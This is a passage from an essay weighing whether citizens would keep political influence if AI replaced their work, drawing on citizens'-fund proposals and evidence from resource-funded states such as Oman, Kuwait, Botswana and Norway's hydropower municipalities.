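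Workers still have nearly all their leverage, but most have little reason to use it yet. They will feel more urgency when jobs disappear, but by then a strike will be less of a threat. Reforms would also have to outlast the conditions that made them possible. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which elites no longer need workers and have no incentive to support a basic income. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, presents this as an unlikely extreme. If he is right about the incentives, though, a basic income would be much easier to win while employers still need staff.

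### Whether a citizens' fund could replace wages

Davidson proposes a way to make such a reform last. The state would tax AI and give everyone some of the money. The law would require people to invest it and spend only the interest each year. Everyone would then have their own income, and the state wouldn't have to redistribute money every year.

Even Norway's oil fund can pay out only about $9,000 a year per Norwegian, so a fund that replaced wages would have to be several times larger relative to the population. AI might create enough wealth for that, if the state could tax it.

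Kulveit and colleagues worry less about the amount of wealth than about who controls it. They argue that if the state hands out the wealth that AI creates, it gains leverage over citizens, who lose their economic leverage over it. Davidson's plan is meant to avoid this by giving people assets instead of benefits. Kulveit replied under Davidson's post that property rights and taxes both depend on state enforcement, so the state would become "more load-bearing".

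Davidson asked why people would rely on it more than they do now, when everyone already relies on it completely. Another commenter replied on Kulveit's behalf that a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

That answer is convincing. Workers need the state to protect their wages, but they also have skills that someone will pay for, even under a different government or in another country. People who live on investments have nothing comparable to fall back on. Davidson's plan still has an advantage over a yearly benefit. A government can let a benefit shrink by failing to raise it with prices, but it would have to take people's property openly, which courts and voters would find easier to notice and resist.

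Norway's fund doesn't offer this protection. Norwegians have no personal accounts in it and control the money only through their votes. The fund can help pay for a society with less work, but it gives people no source of power independent of elections.

Even personal ownership might not keep people influential. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that English aristocrats had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. A citizens' fund could miss out in the same way if it held the wrong companies. One commenter pointed out in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A public fund might get around these limits, but it would have to buy in before most of the gains went to early owners.

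Kulveit's example was the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs for medieval kings, who had a lot of say over the duties and could spend the money. The authority still works in the king's name, but he no longer sets the taxes or spends the revenue. Another commenter objected that kings lost their power through civil war, revolution and the execution of Charles I, not through a slow, unnoticed process. The objection weakens the comparison as an account of gradual change, but citizens could still own a fund in name while other people decide what it pays them.

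## What Gulf states, African states and Norway itself show about responsiveness

Drago and Laine expect a government to listen less to its people when it needs their money less. The records of several places that have lived on oil, diamonds or hydropower for decades only partly support this. They also show that it is easy to mistake good public services for political influence.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

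### Why some autocrats build hospitals

An autocrat with oil gains little from a healthy and educated population, and he may fear one. Eibl and Hertog therefore expect him to keep most of the money for himself and his allies unless an organized mass movement threatens to take over the central government. Schools and clinics can then win over people who might otherwise support the movement, and oil money lets him fund these services without taxing his allies or cutting the army. Separatist movements don't have this effect, because people who want their own country are hard to win over with public services.

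Sultan Said bin Taimur, who ruled Oman when the oil money arrived, put 75% of his 1968 budget into defense and about 2% into health and education combined. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. By 1970 Marxist rebels were gaining ground in the south, and a second group had begun attacks elsewhere. Said's son Qaboos overthrew him that July with British backing. Oman had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Qaboos kept paying for the army too, and it had defeated the rebels by 1976.

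Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern worldwide by comparing countries with statistical doubles, much as Masi and Ricciuti did. In oil-rich countries that faced a serious movement to take over the central government, secondary school enrollment was about 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in the doubles. Access to health care and basic education also became more equal, but repression increased as well. There was no consistent improvement in countries without much oil, or in those that faced separatists. Left-wing movements seem to account for the result, though there were too few movements of other kinds to be sure.

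Drago and Laine cite this research but object that the ruler's incentives stay the same, that he can stop paying once the danger passes, and that AI surveillance and drones could stop revolts. Oman's history is evidence against the idea that rulers soon stop paying, because its government still provides generous services even though its left-wing movements had all but disappeared by the late 1970s. Eibl and Hertog think such programs last partly because cutting them would give opponents a cause to rally around. But this deters only a ruler who still worries about opponents, as Qaboos did when he promised 50,000 new jobs after protests broke out in 2011. The objection about surveillance and drones is therefore the strongest of the three, since a ruler whom AI protected from revolt would lose the main reason Oman's rulers have had to be generous.

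Saudis and Omanis cannot vote their rulers out, but most of them are not destitute. The United Nations puts both countries in its highest category of human development, and Oman's rate of child deaths in 2010 was less than a third of the Middle East average. Both countries do have poor people, many of them migrant workers. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI models, partly so that states keep a reason to look after their citizens. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

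### Kuwait without its parliament

For decades, Kuwait came closer than any other Gulf monarchy to combining oil wealth with accountability. Its elected National Assembly, which dates from 1963, could question ministers, block laws and force individual ministers out. In May 2024, weeks after an election, the emir dissolved the assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Earlier emirs had closed the assembly in 1976 and 1986.

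Kuwait is also among the countries that depend least on their citizens' labor. Foreigners make up about two thirds of the population and do most of the work outside the government. Citizens pay no income tax, and most who have jobs work for the state, which could probably manage with far fewer of them. By Drago and Laine's logic, Kuwaitis should have had very little influence. Yet for most of six decades they elected a parliament that caused their rulers a lot of trouble, often by demanding more benefits.

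When Kuwaitis lost their parliament, they kept their state salaries and free health care, so welfare can continue for a while without accountability. But the government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, and they no longer have a secure claim to the benefits that come with it. An elected assembly might have stopped this, or at least made ministers defend it in public.

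Kuwait is weak evidence of what would happen in Norway because it was never an established democracy. The emir appointed the prime minister and could always dissolve the assembly. Citizens could bargain with the ruling family but could not replace it.

### Congo and Botswana

According to Drago and Laine, mining supplies about a third of state revenue in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. That is close to oil's share in Norway, but the Congolese state provides far less for its people and is far less accountable to them. The Catholic Church's observers reported that the official result of the December 2018 presidential election did not match their data. Congo's recent past includes dictatorship and war, so it had no working democracy that mineral revenue could have corrupted.

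Botswana is a better comparison, because it built its democracy and its diamond industry at about the same time. It became independent in 1966, and geologists found diamonds the following year. Diamonds came to supply about a third of government revenue and most of the country's exports. Botswana held regular elections, but the same party won all of them for 58 years, so no one could be sure it would leave office if it lost. In October 2024 it lost badly, and President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before the count was complete. The opposition leader, Duma Boko, took over.

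More than a quarter of Botswana's labor force was unemployed that year, so people without jobs evidently can help to vote out a government funded partly by diamonds. The ruling party had kept winning while diamond money was plentiful, but before this election demand for diamonds had slumped and the government was short of money. If AI revenue keeps growing, as Drago and Laine expect, voters might have to remove a government that can still afford to buy their support.

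### Taxes and how people earn a living

Drago and Laine worry that a government will lose interest in people it doesn't tax. *Why some countries are immune from the resource curse* (Aytaç, Mousseau and Örsün, 2016) describes a related theory from political science, the "taxation effect", in which people care less about holding a state to account once resource money frees it from having to tax them. Resource money also helps governments buy off or repress opponents.

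Taxes don't guarantee accountability either. Saudi Arabia introduced a 5% value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020 without introducing national elections.

Aytaç and colleagues argue that the usual theory can't explain Norway, but that how people earn their living can. Most Norwegians live on contracts with strangers, such as employers and customers. They want courts and officials who treat everyone alike, because they might need a contract enforced. In a clientelist economy, people depend more on favors from a patron with access to state money. They want their patron in power, and more oil gives the patron more to hand out. In Russia, where such networks were already strong when energy prices rose, the number of government officials grew by 22.7% between 2000 and 2010, while total employment grew by 4.7%.

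In data on 150 countries from 1973 to 2000, Aytaç and colleagues found that resource dependence harmed democracy only in clientelist economies. Every major reversal of democracy in the data also happened in a clientelist economy. Norway had a contract economy by the early 1980s, when oil began to bring in net income.

This explains well why Norway was safe, but it is worrying for a world without work. If AI took their jobs, most Norwegians would depend on the state for a living instead of the market, as clients do. The danger would then depend largely on how the state paid them. A pension that the law grants to everyone on the same terms isn't a favor, and people who live on one have good reason to want honest officials. An income that ministers could raise for their supporters and cut for their opponents would be much more dangerous.

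### Norwegian towns with waterfalls

Norway also has small rentier governments. Municipalities with hydropower plants collect taxes from them and can buy some of the electricity cheaply. Bykle, a mountain municipality of about 900 people, got half its revenue this way in 2007. Because all municipalities follow the same national laws and have similar duties, researchers can compare them to study the effects of the extra money.

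Borge, Parmer and Torvik (2015), in *Local natural resource curse?*, measured municipalities' efficiency, meaning how much they delivered for each krone they spent, across six services, including schools and care for the elderly, from 2001 to 2007. They predicted each municipality's income from its rainfall and the size and steepness of its rivers, which have little to do with how well it runs its services. They did this because a badly run municipality might raise more money to make up for its waste, which could make a direct comparison of rich and poor municipalities misleading. An extra 1,000 kroner of income per person, about $165, lowered efficiency by 2.6 percentage points.

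More money made local governments more wasteful, but its source didn't matter in the way rentier state theory predicts. In a separate comparison, an extra 1,000 kroner from hydropower lowered efficiency by 3.0 points, while the same amount from other sources lowered it by 3.9. Borge and colleagues also doubt the theory because they see no reason why voters should mind wasted tax money more than wasted hydropower money.

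Borge and colleagues' test of this point is weaker than it looks, because mayors didn't have to ask voters for most of the "other" money either. National grants supplied about 35% of municipal revenue, and the national government set the rates of most local taxes. The researchers also couldn't predict this other income from something like rainfall and rivers. They note that national politicians have more freedom than mayors to change laws and institutions. For example, an oil-funded parliament could weaken the courts, which is beyond the power of a municipal council like Bykle's.

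Hydropower income also seems to raise turnout in Norway's municipal elections. Norwegians vote for their municipality and their county on the same day and in the same booth, so *Voting when the Stakes are High* (Andersen, Fiva and Natvik, 2010) could compare turnout among the same voters in two elections. Municipal turnout rose relative to county turnout as hydropower income increased. This relative turnout was about six percentage points higher in the municipality with the most hydropower income than in one with none. Each one-point increase took roughly 9,000 kroner of hydropower income per person, so the effect was tiny in most places.

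The richer municipalities spent more on everything, but they spent a smaller share on schools and elderly care and a larger share on culture, local roads and support for business. Andersen and colleagues suggest that people vote to get some of this money for their own group. This is the opposite of the taxation effect, since voters paid closer attention to money that hadn't come from them. If they mainly competed for favors, that may not be good for democracy, but their attention suggests that untaxed money needn't make citizens passive.

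Payments to individuals may work differently. There is evidence from Alaska, which relies heavily on oil revenue, that people who received a bonus for older residents before an election took less part in politics. A basic income funded by AI would be more like that bonus than like Bykle's budget.

### A cake that voters can't eat

At the national level, Norwegian politicians have mostly refused to spend the oil money as fast as it came in. In *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, Listhaug (2005) found that voters increasingly disliked this, and that their dissatisfaction most likely contributed to a fall in political trust. He considers this a mild form of the resource curse.

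The government was accountable on this issue but not very responsive. Voters could support parties that wanted to spend more, and many did. The Progress Party, which had long campaigned for looser spending, ran the finance ministry from 2013 to 2020. Spending from the fund rose in those years, but the party kept the rule that limits it. Governments may have served Norwegians well by saving the money, but people had to trust their judgment. Citizens would have to trust the government much more if the state did not need their work.

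According to UCLA Luskin's summary, the latest Berggruen Governance Index links declining trust in institutions and rising inequality to growing divisions in Norwegian society. It also reports that the state's fiscal capacity has recently weakened, though public services remain among the best in the world. None of this shows that oil made the government less accountable, and distrustful citizens may even watch their politicians more closely.

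### Whose wishes become policy

The most direct evidence on responsiveness comes from 603 policy proposals that pollsters put to Norwegians between 1966 and 2014. *Affluence and Influence in a Social Democracy* (Mathisen 2022, with online appendix) checked which of them the government adopted within four years. Popular proposals were more likely to be adopted, but most of them still were not adopted in that time. In the main analysis of 397 proposals, one with 20% support had a 17% chance of adoption, and one with 80% support had a 41% chance.

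Mathisen then looked at proposals on which support among people near the top and bottom of the income scale differed by at least ten percentage points. When support among the affluent went from low to high, the chance of adoption rose from 13% to 59%. With the same change among the poor, it rose from 28% to 33%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Poor people did influence economic policy, perhaps because of the unions, or because oil money made it easier to satisfy both groups. Education also mattered more than income, the reverse of the pattern in the United States.

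There are two reasons to doubt that oil explains this inequality. First, Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues (2021) found in *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* that policy also favored the affluent when they combined the Norwegian data with data from Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, none of which depends on oil as Norway does. Second, the inequality in Norway stayed about the same from 1966 to 2014, while the state's oil income grew from nothing to hundreds of billions of kroner a year. If governments ignore ordinary people when they need less tax from them, the inequality should have grown. This is some of the best evidence against that idea, though it can't show that public opinion caused policy, and the state still needed Norwegians' work throughout the period.

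Even so, policy can depart far from public opinion, as it has on taxing the rich in Norway. In a 1983 poll, only 17% of poor, 25% of middle-income and 37% of affluent respondents favored cutting taxes on high incomes, but the government cut them anyway. Norway's top marginal income tax rate fell from about 80% to 40% over the decades in which election surveys asked about such cuts, though no survey showed majority support for them.

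In November 2020, 1,990 respondents to the Norwegian Citizen Panel, a national online survey, set tax rates for ten imaginary people who earned between 100,000 and 100 million kroner a year. For incomes in the bottom 99%, the average answers were within about three percentage points of what such people really paid. For the highest income, respondents wanted a rate of 48%, 23 points above the real one. A second survey in 2021 traced the gap to income from capital. At the time, Norway taxed wages at up to 46.4%, but interest and similar income at a flat 22% and dividends at about 32%.

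This happened in a country with strong unions and a government that needed nearly everyone to work. Citizens' economic leverage was evidently not enough to get them the taxes they wanted, and Drago and Laine may overestimate it. A likely reason is that owners can move their capital abroad more easily than workers can move their jobs. Norwegian governments have followed voters closely on taxing wages but much less closely on taxing capital. If AI replaced workers, nearly all income would come from capital, and voters would have to live on revenue from a tax they have so far had little success in raising.
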